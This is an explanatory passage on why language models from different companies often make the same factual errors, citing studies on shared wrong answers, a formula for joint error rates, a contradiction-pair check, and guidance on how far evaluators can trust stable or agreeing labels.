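If two models guess independently from thousands of codes, they will almost never choose the same wrong one. But models from different companies learn from overlapping web text, so they can learn the same mistake. For example, the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" persisted in both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Models may also fill gaps with the same stereotype or the same better-known related subject.

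Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, tested whether different models make the same errors about writing systems, many of which are obscure. Four models from different companies answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems, such as whether the script runs from right to left. Each model was right 74.5 to 81.5 per cent of the time. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, compared with about five if their errors had been independent.

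Shared training text is a plausible cause, but some questions may be harder for any model, and the answer key is open to dispute. Of the 172 shared errors, 75 came from asking whether a script is "used for religion", and Fukui accepts that experts could disagree about those answers. Saying that hieroglyphs run from right to left was also counted as an error, though their direction varies. Without the religion question, 97 shared errors remain, still far more than would be expected if the models made errors independently.

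Other tests found similar overlap:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent.
- Ding found 15 science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. They gave the same wrong answer to ten, about twice as many as their general preferences among the options would predict.
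- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more.
- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 estimates from different models are worth fewer than two independent ones. The paper names similar training text as one possible cause and the nature of the questions as another.

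Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 30 per cent, both will accept 9 per cent when their errors are independent, 14.5 per cent when ρ is 0.26, and 16.6 per cent when ρ is 0.36.

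Those two correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured with one kind of probe, for pairs of models from different families and from the same family. With that probe, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 per cent for same-family pairs to 8.9 per cent for different-family pairs. With another kind of probe, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Picking more accurate models mattered more than picking unrelated ones.

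Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. An evaluator asks each model about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In the models' written answers, this check exposed between 30 and 78 per cent of the false claims that both models had accepted. It can't expose the rest, because at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

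Agreement between models is stronger evidence for some kinds of label than for others. Two models that give the same seven-digit code probably learned it from related sources, though those sources may be wrong. But if both name an "obstructive subtype", each may have come up with the phrase independently, because it follows a common pattern in medical naming.

### What an evaluator can conclude

The value of a stable answer depends on how often the model is right about the subject in the first place. Suppose a model's answers are stable for 80 per cent of the labels it gets right and 30 per cent of those it gets wrong. Here are the chances that a label is right in two fields:

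| | Well-documented field (90% of labels right) | Obscure field (20% of labels right) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answer | 96% | 40% |
| Unstable answer | 72% | 7% |

Most stable answers in the obscure field are wrong, and unstable ones are very probably wrong too, whereas even unstable answers are usually right in the well-documented field. An evaluator who took a rule such as "accept stable answers" from familiar subjects and applied it to the obscure field would accept mostly wrong labels.

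A label that changes between answers to the same question suggests a guess, once the evaluator has ruled out synonyms and rival classifications. Low stated confidence is also a reason to check a label, though labels stated with high confidence still need checking. A probe's score means little unless its developers have tested it on similar material. If two models give incompatible labels, at least one is wrong, but models that agree may have learned the same error. These signals can help an evaluator decide which labels to check first, but a label that shows no warning signs still needs a source.
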